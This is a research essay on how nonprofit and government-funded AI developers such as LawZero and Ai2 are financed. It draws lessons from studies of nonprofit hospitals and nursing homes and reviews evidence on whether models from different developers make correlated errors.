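LawZero has said that it is a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", according to Alex Riehl of BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. In September 2026 it accepted up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, far more than the philanthropic money it started with. LawZero can now pursue its Scientist AI for some years without finding customers. This protects it from the market, but less clearly from governments, since two of them are its largest funders.

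The two governments want more from the money than safety research. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". It is ordinary for governments to want jobs and infrastructure in return for their money. These aims affect where LawZero works more than what it may conclude, but they also tie a project meant to benefit all of humanity to national plans for AI.

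Government funding therefore changes the source of outside pressure, and whether that is an improvement depends on what LawZero finds. Both governments would probably welcome a method that makes foreign companies' models safer. They might be less pleased if LawZero concluded that a Canadian or German company's model was dangerous, or that governments themselves were adopting AI agents too quickly. The commitment is for "up to" C$300 million, so they may also be able to pay less than that.

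LawZero has an advantage over Ai2, which relied heavily on one fund. Because two governments, private donors and Nvidia contribute to LawZero, it is less likely to lose most of its money if one funder changes its mind. Two governments may also find it harder to agree on a demand than a single government would. An endowment would protect LawZero better, because it could live off the investment income without applying for more funding. But at a typical spending rate of 5% a year, it would need a $1 billion endowment to spend $50 million annually.

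### Small models and cheaper training

A nonprofit can avoid much of the cost by building models for particular tasks. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, presents an agent with 4 billion weights that researches questions by searching over many steps. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments, which other researchers can generate and own. Small models have also improved quickly. An 8-billion-weight version of Ai2's Molmo 2, which works with images and video, beat the original 72-billion-weight Molmo on important tests.

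Lambert thinks medium-sized open models trained for specific tasks can complement the most advanced models at a much lower price. They would suit much of Ai2's scientific and environmental work. They are less useful for studying dangers that appear only in the most capable models, and Lambert accepts that some research needs vast computing power. Companies can also build specialised models, so a nonprofit still has to choose tasks that companies neglect.

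Cheaper training helps with models of any size. Ai2 told GeekWire that training its Olmo 3 base model was 2.5 times as efficient as training Meta's Llama 3.1, measured by chip time per token. Ai2 also used far less text than its rivals, in some cases a sixth as much. Using less text lowers the total bill but not the cost per token, so a developer could combine the two savings.

These savings lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, but they do much less to help a nonprofit catch up with companies, which can use the same techniques and spend what they save on larger models. Ai2 helps companies do this by publishing its methods, and Microsoft has hired some of the people who developed them. A nonprofit with a fixed budget can therefore fall further behind even if its models improve every year.

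### Public computing

Governments can also pay for the computers. Switzerland did this for Apertus, and the NSF is doing it for Ai2 together with Nvidia. The company Cirrascale manages Ai2's new cluster of Nvidia chips, which began operating in May 2026. Four universities, including Hawai'i at Hilo and New Mexico, help lead the programme.

Ai2 argues that a dollar of computing goes further in an open project because other laboratories can use both the finished model and the lessons from the experiments. Suppose ten laboratories each planned a $15 million project in which exploration made up 82% of the cost. Working in secret, they would spend $150 million in total. If one published everything and the other nine could reuse all of its exploration, the total would fall to about $39 million. Real savings would be smaller because the laboratories would want to try different things, but the argument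 is still a strong reason to require publicly funded projects to be open.

This is a weaker reason to expect public computing to produce a frontier model, because companies can read the published experiments too, and lessons from a small model do not always hold for one a hundred times larger. The present programme also relies on a private company to share the cost. A purely public version would avoid that dependence, but Congress or a new administration could cut its budget.

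### Pooling government money

Several governments together could afford much more. Anthropic's costs in the first nine months of 2026 ran at about $46 billion a year. To match that, twenty governments would each have to pay $2.3 billion a year. If a public laboratory without customers could manage on a tenth of that, each would pay $230 million a year, only slightly more than the total that Canada and Germany have together promised LawZero. That sum is large for a research project but small compared with what rich countries spend on defence.

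Agreeing on how to run such a laboratory might be harder than paying for it. Each government would want some of the computers, jobs and contracts, as Canada and Germany did with LawZero. The governments would also have to agree on who could use the finished model, and one that disliked the answer could withdraw its money halfway through. Public pay scales might make it hard to compete with companies for staff. LawZero shows that two friendly governments can fund a nonprofit together, but its funding is less than a hundredth of what matching Anthropic would cost each year.

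### The OpenAI Foundation's wealth

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, is rich enough to change what nonprofits can afford to build. Its 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the foundation aims to spend $1 billion in 2026, mainly on protecting society from AI risks, such as biological threats, and on using AI in the life sciences. That $1 billion could fund Ai2's programme at its present rate for 33 years.

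The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial programmes, covering the life sciences, resilience to AI's risks, and help for charities and communities. None is aimed at building a general-purpose model independent of OpenAI. The Foundation's announcements in September 2026 included public data for health research and AI forecasting for small farmers. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the Foundation's board that month, which may strengthen its judgement about grants for AI safety.

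The Foundation would have a conflict of interest if it tried. Its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, which are valuable because investors expect OpenAI to make large profits. If a free model from a nonprofit took enough of OpenAI's customers to reduce the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion, more than it plans to give away in 2026. If OpenAI's value fell by 10% because it delayed a dangerous model, the Foundation would lose $13 billion. Its directors might accept such losses for the sake of the mission, but they would have less to spend on health and safety.

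Selling OpenAI shares and investing the money elsewhere would make the Foundation less dependent on the company. Large sales will be difficult while OpenAI is private, and selling quickly could lower the price of the Foundation's remaining shares. A nonprofit that accepted the Foundation's money would also need to be free to criticise OpenAI. A single large gift with no conditions would protect that freedom better than yearly grants, since the Foundation could not threaten to stop paying.

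## What happens in other industries where nonprofits and companies compete?

Nonprofit AI developers are too few to compare statistically with commercial ones. American hospitals and nursing homes provide far more data, because nonprofits, companies and governments have run them side by side for decades. Slightly under two-thirds of general hospitals in US metropolitan areas are nonprofit, and companies and governments own roughly equal shares of the rest. Like AI users, patients struggle to judge the quality of what they get.

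### Which services hospitals offer

Hospitals with different types of owners differ most clearly in the services they provide. Horwitz (2005), in *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, studied more than 30 services at urban American hospitals between 1988 and 2000. She sorted the services by profitability, using published research, interviews and trade magazines. Open-heart surgery made money because most patients had Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, which paid well for it. Psychiatric emergency care usually lost money because many patients were uninsured or had Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people.

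Horwitz then estimated how likely each hospital would be to offer a service if it had a different type of owner but the same size, teaching status, region and local population.

| Chance of offering the service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery (profitable) | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Psychiatric emergency care (unprofitable) | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Home health care in 1988 | 17.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% |
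| Home health care in 1996 (profitable by then) | 60.9% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Home health care, change from 1997 to 2000 (after payment cuts) | −37.5 points | −7.7 points | −1.5 points |

Home care offers the clearest evidence that for-profit hospitals respond more to financial incentives than other hospitals do. Medicare paid a fixed sum for a hospital stay but reimbursed the cost of care at home, so a hospital could earn more by discharging patients early and treating them at home. For-profit hospitals quickly entered the home care business, and most of those that entered left after Congress cut the payments in 1997. Nonprofit and government hospitals were much less likely to enter or leave. Patients' needs are unlikely to have risen and fallen that quickly, so the payments are the better explanation.

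Horwitz also tested whether the differences came from access to capital, since nonprofits can borrow tax-free and only for-profit hospitals can sell shares. If that were the reason, one type should have bought more of every kind of expensive machine. For-profit hospitals were more likely to have machines for shattering kidney stones (22%, against 17% of nonprofits), but about equally likely to have MRI scanners (51% against 48%, a gap that could be due to chance). She concluded that the owners' aims explain the pattern better than their access to money.

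For-profit hospitals still provided many services that lost money. Horwitz suggests that a surgical department needs emergency care to support it, and that maternity wards attract families who later pay for other treatment. Offering an unprofitable service therefore does not prove a charitable motive.

Almost a fifth of the hospitals did not respond to the survey, and for-profit hospitals were the least likely to respond. Owners might also choose places where the services they prefer are in demand, but the differences largely remained when Horwitz allowed for the region each hospital served. Horwitz and Austin Nichols later repeated the comparison with surveys from 2014 to 2019, according to Healthcare Economist (2022). Medical Economics reported that government hospitals were still the most likely to offer unprofitable services, followed by nonprofits and then for-profits. Horwitz and Nichols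 could not say whether any type of owner provided a better mix of services.

Ownership seems to have mattered less for how patients fared. *Hospital ownership and cost and quality of care* (2001) followed Medicare patients admitted with four common conditions. Those who went to for-profit hospitals cost Medicare more over the next six months, but survival, physical and mental functioning, and living arrangements did not differ by type of owner.

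Studies of hospital finances also give a reason to distrust large differences between nonprofits and for-profits. *Hospital Ownership and Financial Performance* (Shen, Eggleston and colleagues, 2005) combined the American research published since 1990 and found that studies with weaker methods tended to show bigger gaps.

### Do nonprofit hospitals respond less to money?

Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, is much more critical of nonprofits. He studied what happened when a programme in California began to give hospitals billions of dollars in federal money for treating poor patients. Managers of private nonprofit hospitals responded to the incentive just as strongly as those of for-profit hospitals, and Duggan concluded that the nonprofit managers were "no more altruistic". The extra public spending did not improve poor patients' health.

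The two programmes paid for different things, so this result need not contradict the home care figures. California was paying hospitals to treat poor patients, which a charity might want to do anyway. Even a hospital that cared only about those patients would have responded, because the money let it treat more of them. The response is therefore weak evidence about motives, although the lack of any improvement in health counts against the charitable explanation. Horwitz's study is a better guide to how nonprofits generally behave because it covers the whole country and many services, but Duggan's shows that a well-designed payment can change nonprofits' behaviour as fast as companies'.

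Nonprofit AI developers may be just as responsive to a large grant. That would help a government that knew what research the public needed, but it would be a problem if the government paid for the wrong research.

### Nonprofit hospitals with for-profit neighbours

Horwitz reports that the nonprofits in Duggan's study reacted more strongly to the California payments when they faced for-profit competition. In *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, Horwitz and Nichols (2007) tested whether nearby for-profit hospitals affect nonprofits more generally, using data on 45 services from 1988 to 2005. They measured the for-profit share of the hospitals around each nonprofit, giving more weight to large and nearby hospitals, and compared markets where this share was above 15% with those where it was below 10%.

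Nonprofit hospitals in the more commercial markets were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery and 5.8 points more likely to offer MRI scans. They were 5.9 points less likely to treat HIV and AIDS and 6.0 points less likely to provide psychiatric emergency care. For-profit hospitals did not differ consistently between the more and less commercial markets.

Horwitz and Nichols used this pattern to test ideas about what nonprofit hospitals want. Each idea predicts a different reaction to for-profit neighbours.

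| What nonprofit hospitals might want | Expected reaction to more for-profit neighbours |
|---|---|
| To provide as much good care as they can afford | More profitable services and fewer unprofitable ones |
| To meet the whole community's needs | More unprofitable services, to fill the gaps |
| To make profits and pass them to insiders as pay and perks | No change |

The results fit the first row. A nonprofit hospital can use income from heart surgery to pay for psychiatric care. If a for-profit hospital opens nearby and attracts many of the well-insured heart patients, the nonprofit's mix of services, which used to break even, now loses money. The nonprofit has to find more paying work or close a service, even if its managers care as much about psychiatric patients as before.

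For-profit hospitals also tended to earn higher margins where they faced fewer nonprofits. This makes sense if nonprofits provide more care than a profit-seeking hospital would, leaving less business for their rivals. But Horwitz and Nichols could not rule out that some nonprofits want to provide more care while others want profits.

It is less certain that the for-profit neighbours caused the change, because companies may prefer cities where profitable services are already in demand. Horwitz and Nichols controlled for detailed differences in local age, income and education, and got similar results when they classified each market by its owners in the first year of data. But they found weaker support when they looked only at changes within the same metropolitan area, partly because the for-profit share rarely changed much.

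The pattern has appeared elsewhere, though. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) found it among rural hospitals, and Healthcare Dive reported that their later study of urban hospitals found it again. Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski (2016) found that nonprofit nursing homes were less likely than for-profit ones to put patients in the highest-paying Medicare billing categories, but that both types used those categories more often in markets that for-profit homes dominated.

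Pressures other than competition can also push nonprofits towards paying work. In a passage quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*, Horwitz and Nichols warn that most nonprofit hospitals have small or negative margins. If the law made them provide much more free care, they might close unprofitable services that poor patients need, as they did after the stock market collapse of 2008.

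### How nonprofit nursing homes affect their rivals

Nonprofits may also improve the companies they compete with. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found that when nonprofits had a larger share of the nursing home market, quality was higher at for-profit homes and in the market as a whole.

In the theory behind their study, some families can't tell a good home from a bad one, so a bad for-profit home can charge them the price of a good one. If nonprofit homes are available, families who doubt their own judgement can choose those instead. The bad homes then lose the customers they were exploiting, and the for-profit homes that survive have to satisfy people who are better at judging care. So even a family that never considers a nonprofit can benefit from having some nearby.

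If this is right, a researcher who simply compares neighbouring homes might wrongly conclude that ownership makes no difference. The two types may look equally good because the nonprofits have forced their for-profit rivals to improve.

Nonprofits might have been more common in places where all the nursing homes were good, perhaps because local residents were richer or more active in charities. To address this, Grabowski and Hirth used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that affects the nonprofit share but has no other connection to quality. The results depend on that assumption, but they are better evidence than a plain comparison of markets.

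Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) used a similar method to compare the homes themselves. People tend to choose a home nearby, so living closer to a nonprofit or a for-profit home works somewhat like being randomly assigned to one. The researchers followed patients across the United States who entered a nursing home after hospital treatment between January 2004 and June 2005. Those in nonprofit homes returned to hospital less often within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and daily functioning.

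Cho and Zhu conclude that for-profit homes play an important role in giving more people access to care. An excellent nonprofit home doesn't help a family that cannot find a place in it, so the spread of for-profit homes can be valuable even if their average quality is lower.

Nonprofits and companies may also compete less directly than they seem to. *Entry Decisions and Asymmetric Competition between Non-Profit and For-Profit Homes*, by Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck, uses data on every long-term care facility in Germany to study where homes opened. It finds that a home competes much more strongly with others of its own type, which suggests that nonprofits and companies provide somewhat different care. Families then have a wider choice, but each type puts less pressure on the other.

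### When a strong profit motive helps

Private equity firms buy companies to sell them later at a profit, so their nursing homes are a good place to study an unusually strong profit motive. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* finds that private equity ownership benefited consumers where homes faced a lot of competition but harmed them where a few homes dominated.

The study also found that when a policy made quality more visible to consumers, homes owned by private equity improved much more than other homes. The owners most focused on profit readily cut quality when nobody notices, but they also raise it quickly once customers can see it and go elsewhere.

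The nursing home result suggests that publishing trustworthy safety ratings could greatly affect commercial AI developers if customers cared about them. People harmed by a model who aren't its customers would still be unable to put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor.

### How a mission-led firm can help or harm a market

A mixed oligopoly is a market with a few firms that have different aims. Horwitz and Nichols cite De Fraja and Delbono (1989) as an early model of competition between public and profit-seeking firms. A small example shows why a public firm can help when it has one rival but do slight harm when it has three.

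Suppose every firm makes the same product and the price, p, is 10 minus the total amount sold. Making q units costs a firm q²/2, so each extra unit costs roughly q. The firms choose their output at the same time, each taking the others' output as given.

When a profit-seeking firm sells one more unit, it receives p but lowers the price of the q units it was already selling. Its revenue rises by only p − q, so it stops expanding when this equals the cost of the extra unit, q, which happens at q = p/2. A mission-led firm that wants to maximize the total benefit to society ignores the fall in price, because buyers gain whatever sellers lose. It keeps expanding until the extra unit costs as much as buyers will pay for it, at q = p.

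With two profit-seeking firms, total output is p/2 + p/2 = p. The price is 10 minus total output, so p = 10 − p, which gives a price of 5 and an output of 2.5 for each firm. If one of the two is mission-led, total output is p + p/2 = 1.5p, so p = 10 − 1.5p. The price is then 4, the mission-led firm makes 4 units and its rival makes 2.

Total welfare is what the product is worth to buyers minus what it costs to make. If total output is Q, the product is worth 10Q − Q²/2:

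- **Two profit-seeking firms:** 50 − 12.5 − 3.125 − 3.125 = 31.25
- **One mission-led firm and one rival:** 60 − 18 − 8 − 2 = 32

The mission-led firm raises welfare by 0.75. The same steps give the results for two and three rivals.

| Profit-seeking rivals | Price | Mission-led firm's output | Each rival's output | Welfare | Welfare if every firm sought profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 32.0 | 31.25 |
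| 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 38.8 | 38.9 |

With three rivals, the mission-led firm makes society slightly worse off. Buyers get 1.47 more in value than they would if every firm sought profit, but production costs rise by 1.59. The mission-led firm's last unit costs 2.86 to make, and a rival could have made it for about half as much. The value of the extra output outweighs this waste when there is only one rival, but with three, competition has already pushed the price down, so buyers gain less from the extra output.

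The mission-led firm produces too much because it ignores how its rivals react. When it expands, they cut back, even though they can produce at lower cost. If it could commit to its output before its three rivals chose theirs, it would make only 2.19 units, and welfare would rise to 39.1. A charity that wants to do the most good should therefore leave some of the work to competent companies when there are plenty of them.

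The example also assumes that every firm makes an identical product, so it leaves out the value a nonprofit can add by offering something its rivals don't, such as psychiatric emergency care or a fully open model. Based on these numbers, there is little case for a charity that builds another ordinary chatbot in a crowded market.

### What carries over to AI

The hospital evidence supports the view that ownership affects which work gets done. AI developers, like hospital managers, can largely choose what to provide, and Ai2's wildlife and climate projects resemble the services that for-profit hospitals tend to avoid. The difference may not be the same size in AI, however, and a gap of 7 percentage points in psychiatric care does not measure how much more open or careful a nonprofit laboratory would be.

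For-profit competition should most affect AI developers that depend on customers. OpenAI has to earn money from ChatGPT before it can spend it on unprofitable work, so a rival that takes its best customers also threatens that work. Ai2 and LawZero rely mainly on grants and gifts, which they don't lose when someone subscribes to Gemini. They are more exposed to a shock like the one that hit nonprofit hospitals in 2008, because a stock market fall would leave many donors with less to give.

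The nursing home result, in which nonprofits improved their rivals, is harder to apply to AI. The effect depends on nonprofits having enough of the market for worried customers to switch to them. Very few people use Olmo in place of ChatGPT, so a bad commercial developer would lose almost no business to it. Customers must also be able to recognise a nonprofit and trust it. Horwitz and Nichols explain that the theory behind the nursing home study allows for owners who adopt nonprofit status but care only about profit, which makes the status less informative. AI customers face a similar problem, because developers with very different legal forms make much the same promises.

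Hospitals also compete locally, so researchers can compare a city that has many nonprofits with one that has few. They have no second market to compare for AI, because the leading models are on sale in much of the world at once. A local nonprofit hospital can survive because patients don't want to travel far, but a nonprofit chatbot lacks that protection because users can reach the best commercial model just as easily. However, anyone in the world can download an open model the day it appears, so a small nonprofit developer can reach far more people than a small hospital can.

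Regulation may also make hospitals more alike than AI developers are. As Horwitz points out, hospitals follow the same health care rules whoever owns them, and they employ doctors and nurses trained at the same institutions. This may be why patients did about equally well in hospitals with different kinds of owners. Rules for AI are newer, and developers decide more for themselves, so their owners' aims could make a bigger difference to quality and safety.

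Training a leading AI model also costs far more than an MRI scanner, which cost about $1.5 million in Horwitz's study and which many nonprofit hospitals could afford. In the worked example with one rival, the mission-led firm sells 4 units at a price of 4 and spends 8 making them, which leaves a surplus of 8 because the early units cost less to make than they sell for. If every answer from a chatbot costs about the same to produce, a developer that charges only that cost would need donations to pay for training.

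High setup costs also reduce the value of having another developer. When all the firms in the example seek profit, adding a fourth raises welfare from 36.0 to 38.9. If each firm cost 4 to set up, the fourth would cost society more than it added.

The biggest difference is that poor hospital care mostly harms the hospital's own patients, while a dangerous AI model can harm people who have never used it. Suppose that in the example with one rival, each unit sold did 5 of damage to outsiders. The mission-led firm would count that damage as a cost and produce p − 5 units. The price would be 6, and it would make 1 unit while its rival made 3. Welfare would be 7, compared with 6.25 if both firms sought profit.

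The mission-led firm now helps by making 1.5 fewer units than a profit-seeking firm would, but its rival makes 0.5 more, which offsets a third of the reduction. A charge of 5 per unit on two profit-seeking firms would raise welfare more, to 7.8, because neither firm could gain by ignoring the damage. Real damage from AI would be much harder to measure and charge for, especially if it came from a rare disaster.

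## Do more developers mean more varied AI systems?

A new developer's models can catch the mistakes of existing ones only if they fail on different questions.

When many institutions rely on one model, its mistakes affect all of them at once. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Suppose there are only five banks, and each uses a model that wrongly refuses 10% of good loan applicants. If the five models make unrelated mistakes, about one good applicant in 100,000 is refused by every bank. If the banks share a model, one in ten is.

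### How the idea developed

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both firms and more accurate than the recruiters. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. That firm hires the top candidate on its list, and the other hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its own list.

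If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next candidate on the shared list. If they rank candidates separately, the second firm may spot a strong candidate whom the first underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people overall if both used their own recruiters.

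The proof depends on two conditions. First, when two separate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm ranks less accurately, because better candidates remain. The harm disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since firms using a perfect ranking would hire the two best candidates.

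In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether decision-makers are more likely to reject the same people when their systems share components. Sharing training data reliably made this more likely. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how it was adapted.

The same concern applies when one model checks another. Suppose two models each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases, so the second model catches nine in ten of the first one's mistakes. If the second model gets 60% of the first one's mistakes wrong too, both are wrong on 6% of cases, and the second catches only four in ten. The models' accuracy scores are the same in both situations, so a buyer can't tell from them how much protection the second model gives.

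### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

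Models from different companies made only slightly more varied mistakes than models from the same company. After adjusting for accuracy, two models that both got a question wrong were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger one. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

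Newer studies have also found that models' errors overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the total. Chen had predicted 2.3% from how often pairs of models failed together, so even careful measurements of pairs can understate how often a whole group fails together.

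Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard. Two good students can miss the same difficult exam question without copying from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared when they accounted for the difficulty of each question. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to every model would look like a hard question. The cause makes no difference to a user whose two models both fail, but it matters to someone deciding whether to fund another developer, because that developer's models may do no better on questions that are hard for everyone.

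Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much a less similar partner would help. If two models err at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate at which both err is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models err on 10% of cases, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table applies the formula with the first model's error rate set at 10%.

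| Second model's error rate | Correlation between errors | Both models fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations of 0.36, for pairs of models from the same family, and 0.26, for pairs from different families. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true or false, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the verdicts, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In the table, halving the second model's error rate helps more than switching to a less similar model that is no more accurate.

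Choosing models by how they behave works better than choosing by brand. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file compressor to detect shared patterns in the text of 38 models' answers and measure how differently the models put those answers together. Groups of five that differed most on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. The gain is useful but far smaller than five independent models would achieve.

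### How alike are their open-ended answers?

Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so models have more room to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum of 1. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

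Random pairs are a poor comparison, because two answers to the same question share a topic however original they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. In a new test, 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, and people may often compare time to a river too.

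Studies disagree about whether models are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, models from different providers became more similar in their answers, and the average distance in meaning fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

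*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that answers had converged in overall meaning, by 10% between 2024 and 2026. But compared sentence by sentence, the answers had diverged by 9.6%, and models had become more distinct in their vocabulary and in how they open and close an answer. Models now tend to give the same general idea with different details. Differences in wording make chatbots less monotonous, but they don't prevent two chatbots from giving the same bad advice.

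Models from different countries also express similar values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about morals and values. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that people's preferences varied widely within each of five countries, while models mostly expressed secular and individualistic values in every language tested except Hindi. In Hindi, some models switched to more traditional values.

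### Why separate owners build similar systems

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of public web text, much of it in English, so they can pick up the same errors. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports that roughly 92% to 95% of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3 is in English.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers how far one model can be trusted to check another's software, treats coming from different vendors as weak evidence that two models are independent. Vendors often use the same data, base models and tests. For example, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares the latest Swiss public model with Olmo 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on common benchmarks. Such benchmarks help users choose between models, but they also give developers with very different owners the same targets.

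Shared training methods can also make models' responses more alike. Qiu and colleagues compared two lines of Ai2 models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, at matching stages of training. The average distance in meaning between their responses fell from 0.252, after the models had learned to imitate sample answers, to 0.172 after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. Both lines come from one laboratory, so the effect may be smaller between unrelated developers, but training on such pairs is common across the industry.

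Developers can also train their models on one another's outputs. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. The new model picks up the older one's mistakes and habits along with its skills. Distillation is much cheaper than paying people to write the answers, so a nonprofit with little money has at least as much reason to use it as a company does. Developers can also train on other models' outputs by accident, because the web text they collect now includes writing by chatbots.

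Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and machine-written text may explain the similar answers, but they could not test this because companies keep their training data secret. Either could also explain why Chinese models answer surveys as Americans do.

There is less evidence about chips and staff, and it is unclear how much sharing either one makes models fail on the same questions. Ai2 and LawZero both use computing power from Nvidia, as many companies do. Engineers have spent years tuning such chips and their software for the standard kind of language model, which makes an unusual design slower and more expensive to try. Researchers who change jobs bring their methods with them, as the Olmo team presumably did when it moved from Ai2 to Microsoft.

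### Which developers would add variety?

No one seems to have directly tested whether nonprofit or public models fail differently from commercial ones. Qiu and colleagues included Olmo among their 18 models but did not compare types of owner. The closest evidence comes from Jo and colleagues, who found that models on a large leaderboard of mostly open-weight systems fell into two clusters. The clusters matched the models' makers and families more closely than their accuracy or the subjects they were good at. A model's origin can therefore matter, but this finding doesn't show whether a nonprofit's model would differ more than another company's.

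A developer is more likely to add variety if it changes something the others share. Apertus and the Māori speech models use different data, while LawZero's Scientist AI has a different training aim. The evidence is strongest for different data, since Bommasani and colleagues found that shared data reliably led to repeated rejection. LawZero's approach could make a bigger difference but is still untested.

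Public or local backing does not guarantee that a model will serve local people better. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* tested models from six countries that want AI suited to their own language and culture. Some did much worse than foreign models in their home country's language.

Openness can also reduce variety. If many developers train on the data that Ai2 and EleutherAI publish, their systems will share more components than if each developer had collected its own data. But full release also lets a small group change one part of a model and keep the rest, which makes it cheaper to build something different.

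A funder who wants variety could test for it instead of relying on a developer's legal form. Tieman and Markou's measure requires only the models' answers, so the funder could use it to check whether a new model differs from those already in use. For creative work, a new developer may be unnecessary, since Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers from existing models by changing the instructions.

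### The case for using the best model

Taking the majority answer from several models is often less accurate than using the best one alone. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting brought less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the models' errors had been independent. No group beat the best model, although groups of different models did better than repeated attempts by one model.

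Repeated rejection may also be less of a problem than it seems. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people miss out whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 result, now concludes with Hedden that monoculture is less harmful than its critics have supposed. They take more seriously the objection that relying on a single algorithm loses information that several could combine. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

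Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. Employers hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of several companies, and did worse when they all shared one model. But applicants who found work got jobs they liked more under the shared model, because employers wanted the same applicants, who could then choose between them.

In another of their simulations, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, even when the employers picked their models at random. If the models' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, but having more models did not give everyone an independent chance with each employer.

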